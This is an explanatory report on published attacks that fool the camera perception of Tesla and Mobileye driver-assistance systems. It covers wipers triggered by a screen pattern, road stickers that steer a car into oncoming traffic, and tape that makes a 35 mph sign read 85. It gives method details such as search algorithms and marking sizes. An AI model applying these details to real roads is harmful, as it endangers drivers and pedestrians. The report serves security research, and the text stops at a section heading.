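# Demonstrated attacks on the camera perception of Tesla and Mobileye driver-assistance systems

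## What do the cameras in these cars control, and what counts as an attack on them?

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) warns the driver or controls speed or steering while a human remains responsible for the car. Many such systems depend on a camera behind the windscreen and on software that finds lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and road signs. Tesla sells one called Autopilot. Mobileye, an Israeli company owned by Intel at the time of the tests, supplies camera systems to several carmakers and used to supply Tesla. In 2019 and 2020, three research groups showed that a person outside such a car could make the camera software misread the road without connecting to the car's electronics. The consequences depend on which functions use the camera software's output and what equipment each car has.

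### From the picture to the steering wheel

Older Teslas have the simpler system, and the public knows how it works largely because federal investigators examined a Model S after a fatal crash. The car was on Autopilot when it drove under a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. According to Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017), a single one-megapixel monochrome camera near the rear-view mirror films the road ahead. Its images go to a Mobileye processor, which identifies the objects in them and combines the result with readings from a radar behind the front grille. Autopilot adds data from twelve ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers, which mostly detect close objects at low speed, and builds a model of the moving and stationary objects around the car. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) uses this model to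 hold a set speed and keep its distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer uses it to keep the car in its lane. Together they compute the torque, braking and steering the car needs and send the commands over the CAN bus, the network that links the car's control units.

The most detailed account for later cars is Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), for which the Chinese team reverse-engineered the software of a Model S. The team warned that its reconstruction might not match Tesla's own design. Each camera frame first goes through tone mapping, which compresses a wide range of brightness into the range that the neural network accepts. The network takes in the frame and returns numbers, such as the probability that a given spot belongs to a lane line. The team was surprised to find that one large network did most of the jobs, including detecting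 lanes, cars and other objects. Further routines filter out false detections, track the remaining detections from frame to frame and enter them on an internal map. A controller locates the car on this map and decides where it should go, and another program turns the decision into messages to the power steering.

The controller in this design receives reports from the camera software rather than images. Anyone who can change those reports can change the car's path, so Keen Security Lab saw little point in working out how the controller makes its choices. Other sensors can catch some errors. Radar, for example, measures the distance to a vehicle in front. The team found no such check for lane lines, which the car recognized using the camera alone, and Autosteer followed the result.

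Errors in processing camera images can cause a crash without an attack. On 23 March 2018, a 2017 Model X was travelling on Autopilot along a highway in Mountain View, California, when its lane-keeping function steered it left into the paved triangle between the main road and an exit. The car hit the crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the steering to limitations in the software that processed the camera images, and found that the car had not alerted the driver.

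The driver is responsible for catching such errors. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and Autopilot is Level 2. The NTSB calls this partial automation, meaning that the car controls steering and speed together while the driver must supervise constantly and step in when something goes wrong, whether or not a warning sounds. In Mountain View, the driver did not correct the steering or try to avoid the barrier, and investigators thought a game on his phone had most likely distracted him.

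### Which cars, which chips

Teslas of the first hardware generation (HW1) carry the EyeQ3, a Mobileye vision chip also used in many cars of other makes. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, reports that more than 40 million vehicles have Mobileye cameras. An HW1 Tesla has traffic-sign recognition (TSR), which finds and reads road signs in the camera images, and its cruise control can adopt the speed limit that the camera reads. McAfee found that the newest Teslas of early 2020 did not appear to read signs at all.

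HW2.5, the generation that Keen Security Lab took apart, runs Tesla's own vision software on a customised Nvidia computer. Its successor, HW3, also uses Tesla's software. A result from an HW1 car therefore applies to Mobileye's product as Tesla used it in 2016, and is weak evidence about later Teslas, which have different cameras, chips and software.

Sources differ on when Tesla and Mobileye parted. On 26 July 2016, Mobileye announced that it would not work with Tesla beyond the EyeQ3. Globes' *Mobileye to end cooperation with Tesla* mentioned a report that supplies would stop in the third quarter of that year, but Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, told investors that shipments would continue for the "near future", and perhaps longer (Los Angeles Times, *Automotive tech firm Mobileye will end its partnership with Tesla*, 2016). An unnamed Tesla source told Fortune (2016) that the company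 meant to replace Mobileye with its own camera software. The replacement came on 19 October, when Tesla announced that every car then in production had new hardware, which included eight cameras (Fehrenbacher, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*, 2016). In 2020, Fortune (2020) and CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* dated the end of Tesla's use of Mobileye to 2016, while ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* gave 2017.

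2016 is the better date for cars leaving the factory. The later date may reflect the remaining shipments and support that Shashua described, though that is a guess. Teslas with the EyeQ3 stayed on the road after the partnership ended, and McAfee still counted a sizeable number of them in 2020.

Mobileye also sells a camera system, the 630 PRO, that works independently of a car's own controls. It consists of a camera on the windscreen and a small display in front of the driver. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, a 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, reports a test of one in a Renault Captur and classes it as Level 0. The system gives visual and audible alerts when the car drifts out of its lane, follows too closely or is about to hit a vehicle or a pedestrian, and it displays the speed limits that it reads. A misread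 image can therefore produce a wrong number on the display or a false alarm, but it can cause harm only through what the driver does in response.

### Adversarial examples and the stickered stop sign

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, usually while a human still reads it correctly. Keen Security Lab reprinted a well-known case from 2014, in which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added faint, carefully computed noise to a photograph that a network had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The network then labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

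The panda is a digital attack, in which the researcher edits the numbers in an image file. In a physical attack, the researcher alters the scene that the camera photographs, which is much harder. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, and so does the light. The researcher can alter a sign but not the background behind it. A change as faint as the panda's noise may be too small for the camera to register, and printers can't reproduce every colour.

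Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and internal weights and can calculate which changes will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without that knowledge. They may feed in inputs and watch the output, or they may develop the attack on their own model and then try it on the closed one, which is called a transfer attack. According to McAfee, transfer works when the two systems rely on similar enough features of the image, such as raw pixel values.

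The most cited physical attack on a road sign is the work of Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2018. Their starting point was the usual digital problem:

find the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) = t

Here x is the picture of a sign, f the classifier (a model that assigns a label to a picture), δ the change, and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. To get a change that survives outdoors, they searched instead for the δ that minimises

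λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t )

M is a mask that confines the change to patches on the sign, which the researchers shaped to look like graffiti. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce. J measures how far the classifier's output is from t. The average runs over many pictures xᵢ of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and Tᵢ moves the patches to fit each picture. The average matters most, because a change that succeeds in only one photograph scores badly.

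The team put the resulting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier trained on American signs labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" from all fifteen camera positions in the stationary test, 5 to 40 feet away. The team then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Similar stickers made a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, output "Speed Limit 80" for 80% of the stationary pictures and 87.5% of the frames from the moving car.

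Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves and used full knowledge of how they worked to attack them. They left black-box attacks, which are made without that knowledge, as an open question. They also cropped every picture to the sign by hand, a step that a car's software would have to do itself. With a rougher automatic crop, the rate at which the classifiers misread the sign as intended fell to 70% on the first and 60% on the second.

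Press accounts later omitted these limits. CBS News wrote in 2020 that the stickers had fooled a self-driving car, and ITPro wrote that they had made one move. The experiment used only a phone on a car and a classifier that did not control the car. Misreading a stop sign would also have had little effect on a production car of the time. McAfee's researchers began by reproducing published stop-sign attacks but switched to speed-limit signs because cars did not yet rely on stop signs to brake. Others adopted the stop-sign method to attack cars, but the original work is not itself evidence that a car on sale would fail.

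### Breaking in, blinding, misleading

One way to attack a driver-assistance system is to take over its computer. Keen Security Lab also did this, remotely gaining full control of the Autopilot computer in its Model S. The team then steered the car with a gamepad, without limit when it was parked and also at high speed under cruise control. Tesla closed the remote route that the team had shown in 2018 after the team reported it. Nassi and colleagues put the 2015 attack in which hackers remotely stopped a Jeep on a highway in the same class. Such intrusions are ordinary computer security problems, usually fixed with a software patch.

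Attackers can also disable the sensor or corrupt its signal. Jonathan Petit and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), found that a laser aimed at a camera could permanently destroy it, and that infrared light could plant false readings in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Chen Yan, Wenyuan Xu and Jianhao Liu, in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), attacked the camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors of a Tesla Model S and made it misjudge the distance to nearby obstacles. Nassi and colleagues, who summarise both studies, doubt that either attack would work on a moving car, since the attacker has to keep special equipment at a particular distance from it. They are not neutral judges, because they were presenting a less demanding method of their own, but the practical difficulty is clear. Keen Security Lab left blinding out of its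 lane tests because it is well known that lane recognition fails when the camera is covered, and that failure reveals nothing about the recognition software.

The attacks in the rest of this report place something misleading in the camera's view without tampering with the camera or the computer. The camera captures the scene accurately, but the software misinterprets it. The attacker needs access only to something the camera will see, such as a sign, a stretch of road, a wall or a screen. The attacker may want the system to miss a real object (a hiding attack) or to report one that is not there (an appearing attack).

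Not all of these attacks are adversarial examples in the strict sense. A phantom, for example, is a flat image, projected or shown on a screen, that a system treats as a real object or sign. The software may read a projected speed limit correctly and be wrong only in treating the projection as a physical road sign.

Preparing an attack can take more access than carrying it out. Keen Security Lab used its access to the car's computer to study the vision software and tune its attack images, but the finished attacks on the wipers and lane-keeping did not require breaking into the computer.

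The three main demonstrations are all of this last kind. In March 2019 Keen Security Lab reported that a picture on a screen switched on the wipers of its HW2.5 Model S, and that small stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane under Autosteer. In February 2020 McAfee reported that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made HW1 Teslas read 85, and that a car in cruise control began to speed up in response. Later in 2020 Ben Nassi's group at Ben-Gurion University reported that phantoms, images projected or flashed for a fraction of a second, made Teslas brake and the Mobileye 630 PRO issue false alerts.

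## How did a picture on a screen switch on a Tesla's wipers?

The picture switched on the wipers because the neural network that Tesla uses to detect rain gave it a high score. Conventional automatic wipers use an optical sensor that measures light reflected from the windscreen, and they start when raindrops have weakened the reflection enough. The Tesla had no such sensor. In its system, first released in software update 2017.50.3, a fisheye camera with a 120-degree view photographs the windscreen, and the network returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the glass is wet. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), by another research group, describes the attack as noise on a display "fooling the visual sensor of the system". That sensor is the camera, which correctly recorded a television showing a pattern, so strictly speaking the error was in the network's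 score.

Tencent Keen Security Lab found that this network, which Tesla's software labels a rain classifier, is separate from the large one that detects lanes and cars. The software for the fisheye camera does little besides classify rain. A controller combines the classifier's output with the driver's sensitivity setting and some other conditions, picks a wiper speed and sends it over the CAN bus to the wiper motors. The team started its study of Autopilot with the wipers because they have almost no connection with tracking or route planning. The software compares a score with a threshold, so an attacker has only one number to raise.

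### What root access gave the team

The test car was a Model S 75 with HW2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The team had root access (full administrator control) to its Autopilot computer, building on the lab's earlier work. In *Over-the-Air*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2018) had broken into a Tesla through its web browser and from there into the Autopilot computer. Tesla fixed the flaw that gave root access on version 2018.6.1 in its 2018.24 release.

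Root access let the team replace the camera frame with its own image just before it reached the wiper network, and read the network's score. The team could not see how the network arrived at that score, because Tesla had converted its arithmetic from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers for speed, and some of the layers were Tesla's own and existed only as compiled code. The team therefore treated the network as a black box, even though it had complete control of the computer running it.

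Feeding an image straight to the network requires root access every time, whereas showing a picture on a screen requires it only during development, while the researchers are reading scores to improve the picture. Using the finished picture against another car assumes that a picture tuned on one car also works on others. This is plausible for cars with the same cameras and software, but the team listed only one test car and did not report trying the picture on a second.

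### Searching with one query a second

Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Without the network's weights, an attacker has to estimate it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, a method that Keen Security Lab tried, nudge one pixel value up and then down and compare the two results:

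gᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here x is the image, f is the quantity the attacker wants to change, h is a small step, and eᵢ selects pixel value i. Each estimate takes two queries. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

Chen and colleagues made this practical by searching for a small noise image, enlarging it to full size, and updating only 128 values at a time. Their method succeeded against a large image classifier on 88.9% of the test pictures, taking about 20 minutes for each, but it needed up to 192,000 gradient estimates, or 384,000 queries, per picture. The team attacking the Tesla had to upload each image to the car and wait at least a second for the result, so the same attack would take more than four days. The team tried larger steps, but the results were not good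 enough. It also tried a transfer attack from a substitute network, but training a good substitute takes a great deal of computation and many outputs from the original network. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses the term "query-limited setting" for cases where an attacker can make only a limited number of queries, and lists slow responses from the model as one cause.

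The team then turned to particle swarm optimization, which makes no use of gradients. Its inventors, Kennedy and Eberhart, proposed it as a simulation of how flocks of birds look for food, according to Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might NOT Be Giants*. Each particle is one candidate solution, and it moves through the space of possible solutions by a simple rule:

vᵢ(t+1) = w·vᵢ(t) + c₁r₁·(g − xᵢ(t)) + c₂r₂·(pᵢ − xᵢ(t))

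xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t+1)

The position xᵢ is a candidate pattern of noise to add to the camera image, and vᵢ is its velocity. The first term keeps the particle moving roughly as it was. The second pulls it towards g, the best position any particle has found so far, and the third pulls it towards pᵢ, the best position this particle has found. The constants w, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each term, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers that keep the particles from all following the same route. The rule uses the scores only to decide which positions were best.

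Keen Security Lab started with a swarm of 50 random noise patterns. Each was the size of the camera image, with no value above 1000 on the image's 16-bit scale. In every round the car scored all 50, which must have taken most of a minute or longer, and the patterns then moved according to the two pulls. The score rose and then levelled off after "several" rounds; the team gave no exact number.

Later work supports the choice of a swarm. Mosli and colleagues used their own version of the method against a classifier of ordinary photographs and needed an average of 2,833 queries per picture, which would take about 47 minutes at one a second. They put ZOO at 1,280,000 queries, more than three times the number that follows from Chen and colleagues' own description, but the swarm needed far fewer on either count. Its success rate was somewhat lower, at 82%, and its changes to the pictures were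 about three times as large. A swarm tends to settle quickly on a good solution that is not the best one. That was enough for the wipers, since any score above the threshold would switch them on.

### From an uploaded image to a television

In the digital test, the swarm raised the score of a dry-windscreen image from 0.0113 to 0.8204. The team gave 0.25 as an example of the threshold, but the sensitivity setting may well change the actual value. A person can hardly tell the altered image from the original. When the team uploaded the altered image to the Autopilot computer with the automatic wipers on, the wipers began to run very fast.

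An attacker cannot do this from outside the car, because the altered image differs from the original all over, and nobody can adjust every pixel that a camera records. The stop-sign researchers needed to change only the sign, but the rain classifier uses the whole picture because raindrops can land anywhere on the glass. Keen Security Lab tried confining the noise to a patch. The score fell but stayed above the threshold. Even so, the patch was hard to reproduce physically, since its shape and brightness had to be right in the camera's view. The team also got poor results when it limited the number of altered points.

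The researchers then stopped trying to turn the digital noise into a physical object and included a physical display in the search from the start. They showed a picture on an electronic display in front of the car, the fisheye camera filmed it, and the network scored the frame. An optimization algorithm used the score to produce more pictures. The team called this end-to-end adversarial example generation.

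This arrangement removed much of the difficulty of physical attacks. Eykholt and colleagues had needed to average over many photographs to allow for changing conditions. Because each picture was tested on the car itself, its score already reflected the colours of the display and the distortion of the lens. The fisheye lens, for instance, makes the display look much smaller than an ordinary lens would, so a picture that worked only at a larger size would have scored badly. The drawback is that the search allows only for conditions present while it runs, so a picture tuned in front of a parked car has not been tested against the changes in distance and light it would meet on a road.

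The team first tried pictures of salt-and-pepper noise, a scatter of isolated black and white pixels, in both grey and colour versions. The score hardly rose, and the researchers suspected that the camera's resolution was too low to pick up such fine detail.

Worley noise, a texture from computer graphics, switched on the wipers when the team showed it on a television, just as sprinkling water on the windscreen did. A program makes this texture by scattering points at random over an image and shading each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point. The result is a pattern of rounded cells that can look like pebbles, living tissue or water. The researchers suggested that it worked perhaps because the network responds mainly to texture.

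Worley noise may have worked because its cells are larger than single pixels, and so survive a low-resolution camera, or because its texture looks something like drops. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Salt-and-pepper noise made of larger blocks would have shown which mattered, but the team did not report trying it. There is also some evidence that the pattern need not resemble rain. In *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021), faint Worley noise over a photograph of a speedboat led an ordinary image classifier to label it "seashore" when the pattern had 50 points and "torch" when it had 100. The texture may therefore disrupt image networks in general.

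Worley noise may also have had a practical advantage. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) recommends a related texture, Perlin noise, for black-box attacks with few queries because a handful of parameters controls the whole image. An attacker can search over those parameters instead of individual pixels, which matters when each query takes a second. Keen Security Lab did not describe which features of the Worley picture its algorithm adjusted, so how much this helped is unknown.

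### What the team did not report

The wiper experiment shows that a displayed picture can start the wipers of a car with a dry windscreen, but not how reliably. Keen Security Lab did not report how many times it tried the finished picture, how often the wipers started, or how far the screen was from the car. Tesla, in its reply to the lab, said that the television had stood directly in front of the windscreen. The lab suggested that an attacker could put a display at the roadside or on the back of a vehicle in front, as some Chinese taxis carry advertising screens in their rear windows, but it described no test of either arrangement and none with the car moving.

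The team set out to start the wipers on dry glass and reported no attempt to keep them off in rain, which would be the more dangerous fault. It also claimed that conventional rain sensors do not have this weakness. This is reasonable, since those sensors measure reflection from the glass and do not interpret images, but the lab stated it as common knowledge and did not test such a sensor.

### The gamepad was a different kind of attack

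The gamepad steering in the same paper was a conventional software intrusion that did not involve the cameras. The gamepad sent signals over Bluetooth to a mobile device, which translated them into steering commands. Code that the researchers had inserted into the Autopilot computer received the commands over Wi-Fi or the mobile network and wrote them into the computer's normal messages to the power steering. The attack needed root access throughout, and the car's own software limited it. Just after a shift from reverse to drive, for example, it worked only at around 8 km/h, apparently because the computer was in its automatic-parking mode. Several press reports confused this intrusion with the attacks on perception. The Register's *You could make Tesla's Autopilot swerve into traffic with a few stickers* (2019) attributed the wiper result first to malware that manipulated the fisheye camera's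 feed and mentioned the screen only as another method. That description fits the uploaded image but not the television. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Calls Hackers' Findings of Tesla Autopilot Flaws 'Solid Work'* (2019) listed the wipers, the gamepad and the road markings together without distinguishing them. Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* made the opposite mistake and wrote that the lab had used misleading images "instead of directly hacking" the software, although the researchers had hacked the computer to develop those images. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* made the distinction, noting that the team had hijacked the steering by "another method".

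## How did stickers on the road lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane?

The car's software detected the stickers as a lane line, and Autosteer followed it across an intersection onto the wrong side of the road. Tencent Keen Security Lab demonstrated this on the same HW2.5 Model S whose wipers it had switched on. The team had first tried to make the software miss a real line, which was much harder.

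### How the car found its lane

The large network that handles most of the camera work outputs, among other things, a 640 by 416 grid of lane probabilities. Each number is the network's confidence that one spot in the picture belongs to a lane line. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, class this design as segmentation, in which the model labels each pixel as on or off a line and a separate step turns the chosen pixels into lines.

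In the Tesla, a series of routines did this second job. They blurred the map, searched it for lines along a virtual grid, and described each line by a few control points, much as drawing software describes a curve. They then filtered the lines, sorted the remaining ones by type, and passed them to the lane-departure warning and to the internal map that the controller uses to steer. The software also recorded the position of the road shoulder and a history of earlier lanes.

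A painted line therefore affected the steering only if it produced high enough numbers in the grid and passed the filter. An attacker could try to lower the numbers where there was a real line or raise them where there was none.

### Erasing a real line

As with the wipers, Keen Security Lab fed altered camera frames to the network and read the resulting lane map. The lab worked out which pixels of the frame corresponded to which part of the map, so it could change only the left lane line and the area around it. It then used several optimization algorithms to alter that area, correcting for perspective so that the patches would match something lying flat on a road.

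Strong noise on the line made it vanish from the map, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Patches around the line in the edited picture also made it vanish. The team laid similar patches on a real road, and the car's central display then showed only the right-hand line. These patches were the smallest change the team managed, but it still thought they were too conspicuous for a driver to miss. It concluded that the lane recognition was robust and that an attacker would find it hard to disable with unobtrusive road markings while the Tesla was moving.

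The team was searching a closed network from the outside, so its failure to find a small patch does not prove that none exists. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot with full knowledge of the system. They designed patches that look like dirty road repairs and leave the real lines visible. In simulations built from 80 recorded driving scenes, the patches pushed the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time. Such patches are large, though, and the ones Sato and Chen used in a later comparison were 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long.

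### Why a robust detector may report lines that do not exist

Keen Security Lab suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many pictures of broken and partly covered lane lines, because they are common on real roads. The team reasoned that a network that recognizes a line from its worn remains might also mistake a few unrelated marks for one.

This is a conjecture. The team had no access to Tesla's training data, and testing the idea would have required two otherwise identical networks, one trained with worn lines and one without. The reasoning is plausible, since lowering a detector's threshold makes it miss fewer faint lines but report more false ones.

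Tesla's training data may not be the whole explanation, though. Sato and Chen adapted the lab's attack to four openly available lane-detection models, all trained on the same public dataset. For each of 60 test cases, they searched for the most damaging single line to draw on the road. They measured accuracy as the share of sampled points at which the detected line lay within 20 pixels of the true one. Accuracy fell from 89% to 72% for the segmentation model, the type closest to Tesla's. For two of the others it fell from 94% to 78% and from 87% to 58%. The fourth, which was the least accurate to begin with, barely changed (72% to 68%). Drawn lines evidently confuse networks that Tesla had no part in training, although the public dataset may contain worn lines too.

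### Three squares in a picture, some stickers on a road

To test the idea, Keen Security Lab added three tiny squares to an image from the car's camera. The software detected a lane line there with high confidence. The team then stuck what it called "some small stickers" on the ground at an intersection, but did not say how many it used or how big they were.

Many press reports merged the two experiments. Sophos News (2019), The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* and the account quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic* all said that the lab had put three stickers on the road. Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* wrongly described the squares as being on the road, not in the picture. MIT Technology Review was more careful, describing "a series of small stickers".

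The mistake makes the physical attack look better documented than it is. The three squares were enough to mislead the network in an edited picture, but that doesn't show how many stickers it took on asphalt.

### Across the intersection

The test took place where traffic keeps to the right, so a car in its proper lane has the centre line on its left. Lane lines stop at an intersection and resume on the far side, so the car has to cross a gap without them. The lab's account uses "lane" for both a lane and the line beside it. If it means the line here, as the outcome suggests, the drive went as follows.

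1. The car approached under Autosteer in the correct lane.
2. The software treated the stickers as the continuation of the car's right-hand line and ignored the real centre line on the far side, which should have been its guide on the left.
3. The car followed the stickers to the left. When it reached the middle of the intersection, the software picked up the real centre line and treated it as the right-hand edge of the lane.
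4. The car kept to the left of that line, and so drove into the oncoming lane.

The stickers had to turn the car only until the real centre line on the far side of the intersection came up on the wrong side of it. From then on, normal lane-keeping held the car in the oncoming lane. This may be why so little material was enough. Sato and colleagues calculated that fooling a single camera frame moves a car running OpenPilot at 45 mph by at most 0.3 millimetres, because the software limits how fast the steering angle can change. An attack therefore has to work on many frames in a row, and at the intersection the real centre line misled the car in the later frames.

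Sato and colleagues objected that the lab had fooled the car only on a stretch without lane lines, where lane-centring is not designed to work. They are right that the result does not carry over to a road with intact lines, and the lab's own difficulty in erasing a line supports their objection. But the test car's Autosteer did not switch itself off at the intersection and kept steering by whatever line the software reported.

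The more serious weakness is that Keen Security Lab did not report the number of runs, the speed, or whether anyone touched the wheel. It also did not describe a control run through the same intersection without stickers. A lane-keeping system that can no longer detect the lane lines may drift on its own, so only a control run could show how much of the swerve the stickers caused.

### The 2021 follow-up

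Some of these details appeared two years later in *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a longer study published at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference. It is not an independent replication, since five of the eight authors worked at Keen Security Lab and the team used the same car model, hardware generation and software version as in 2019. The team did not cite the earlier paper and called its own work the first investigation of lane detection in a real vehicle, so it is unclear whether its crossroads drive was a new one.

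The researchers traced where the car's computer stored the incoming camera image and the outgoing lane map, so that they could change the image and read the resulting map. They also covered the three front cameras in turn and found that the car used only the main camera to detect lanes.

They then described each candidate marking by eight numbers: its length, its width, three distances that fix its position, its rotation, how much brighter it is than the ground, and how many copies there are. A standard camera model converts a point on the road into a pixel:

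u = Fx·X/Z + cx

v = cy − Fy·Y/Z

X, Y and Z are the point's sideways, vertical and forward distances from the camera, and u and v are its column and row in the picture. Fx and Fy come from calibrating the lens, and (cx, cy) is the centre of the picture. Every candidate was designed as a strip that a person could stick to the ground, unlike the digital noise in the wiper test.

The search looked for the marking x with the highest score:

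S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_mark(x)

V_lane adds up the network's confidence over all the pixels of the false line, and V_mark adds up the extra brightness over all the pixels of the marking. A faint, small marking that produces a strong line scores high, and one that produces no line scores zero. Jing and colleagues compared five search algorithms, and particle swarm optimization, also used in the wiper attack, found the best markings. They also tried starting with a large strip and shrinking it one dimension at a time, but that took 1,262 runs of the lane detector to reach a score of 369, while the swarm reached 450 in 87 runs.

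The researchers ran the search on five pictures taken by the car, including one of a dim underground garage and one of a dirty street corner. The software had found no line on the chosen side in any of them before the markings were added, which gave the digital tests a baseline that the 2019 intersection drive lacked. The best markings were 1 to 5 centimetres wide, 59 to 133 centimetres long, and only 7 to 28 steps brighter than the ground on a scale of 256. Clean ground gave the highest score (579) and the dirty corner the lowest (108), presumably because a faint strip stands out less among stains. Strips that ran straight ahead worked better than slanted ones, and the number of strips made little difference.

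These markings are small, but drivers may still notice them. V_mark is a sum of pixel values, and Jing and colleagues did not test it on people. They offered a photograph from the driver's seat and their own judgement that a human would hardly notice the sticker. Sato and colleagues did run a user study on their own patches.

On a real road the team could not control brightness as finely, so it used white stickers, which were easier for the camera to detect and presumably easier for a driver to see. The researchers tested a single strip 1 centimetre wide and 1.5 metres long, and a pair of strips of the same width, each 40 centimetres long. They drove towards the stickers from 15 metres away to 3 metres away and recorded 60 lane maps on the way. The software detected the single straight strip as a line over the whole distance. Turning the strip by 15 or 30 degrees clearly weakened the detected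 line, while darkness left it as strong or made it stronger. These drives measured only what the software detected, not how the car steered.

The steering test took place at a crossroads, with the car in Autosteer at an average of more than 40 km/h. Jing and colleagues stated that nobody intervened. Just before the crossing, the software detected the false line and the car began to swerve. It ended up 5.1 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane, and kept going. Sato and colleagues estimated that a sideways error of about 0.29 metres is enough to take a car out of its lane on a local road.

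The follow-up gives the car's speed, how far it deviated, and the fact that the driver did not correct it. The team did not report how many times it ran the crossroads test, or any run without stickers. It gave sticker sizes for the detection drives but not for the crossroads. The evidence is therefore one well-described drive, along with good evidence that markings of this kind make the software detect a line. The stickers probably caused the swerve, but one drive doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

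The swerve must have taken longer than Jing and colleagues reported. They wrote that the car needed only 0.918 seconds to move the 5.1 metres sideways, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds a driver takes to react to something unexpected. At 40 km/h a car covers 10.2 metres in 0.918 seconds, exactly twice the sideways distance, so they may have assumed a straight path at 30 degrees to the road. A car that starts by driving straight ahead would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s² to move that far in that time, more than gravity and more than ordinary tyres can provide.

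### Rejecting a lane that leads into oncoming traffic

Keen Security Lab and Jing and colleagues both proposed defenses, but neither team built or tested them. Keen suggested that a car should recognize when a lane leads into oncoming traffic and ignore it, an ability the lab considered necessary for any car that drives itself on roads open to oncoming traffic. Jing and colleagues suggested that the software could reject lines that are much thinner than real ones or bend too sharply, and that Tesla could add fake markings to its training pictures. They also suggested that the controller could check the lane against other vehicles, radar or satellite positioning, and that the car could warn the driver and hand back control when a line looks abnormal.

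A filter that rejects thin lines would lose the car some of the robustness that the lab had admired, because worn paint can be thin and patchy too. It would also work only if the attacker used thin strips. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes using screens on private land to cast a shadow with a bright gap in it, which lane detectors detect as a line, without placing anything on the road. In a road test, the attack made a car fitted with a Comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device, leave its lane.

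Checking the direction of the lane avoids both problems, and in the 2021 drive the car already had some of the information needed to do this. Before the crossroads the software correctly placed the centre line on the car's left, and a moment later it placed it on the right. A system that kept track of which line divided the two directions could have detected the contradiction, whatever the false line was made of. The check would not help where a false line leads off the road instead of across it.

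## How did a strip of tape turn a 35 mph limit into 85?

A piece of black electrical tape about two inches long lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the digit as an 8. When the driver switched on the cruise control, it took 85 mph as its target. McAfee found this after 18 months of work, much of it on a sign classifier that the company had built itself. The attacks on that classifier were elaborate, and it is doubtful how much that work contributed to the tape attack that became famous.

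### Stickers for a webcam

McAfee's *Introduction and Application of Model Hacking* (2020) describes how the team started by reproducing the stop-sign attack of Eykholt and colleagues. The team trained a classifier on LISA, a public collection of road-sign pictures, and connected it to an ordinary colour webcam. The classifier coped well with changes of light and viewing angle and with partly covered signs. Over several months the team wrote code to fool it, first by editing image files and then with stickers. Some attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success, while others aimed for a wrong label chosen beforehand. One set of stickers, with carefully chosen colour, size and position, made the classifier label a stop sign "Added Lane".

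McAfee's stop-sign stickers fooled a classifier the team had trained itself, not a car, according to Information Age. Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of advanced threat research, and his colleague Celeste Fralick demonstrated them in 2019, before the company published its Tesla results.

The team then moved to speed-limit signs, which some cars do act on. Its classifier identified an unaltered 35 mph sign with 95.93% confidence. It still read the sign correctly when the researchers covered part of it or, as a control, put stickers on it at random. When they put stickers in calculated positions, it read 45, which showed that the failure depended on where the stickers were. One of these attacks also fooled three well-known network designs, Inception-V3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

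### From the webcam to the EyeQ3

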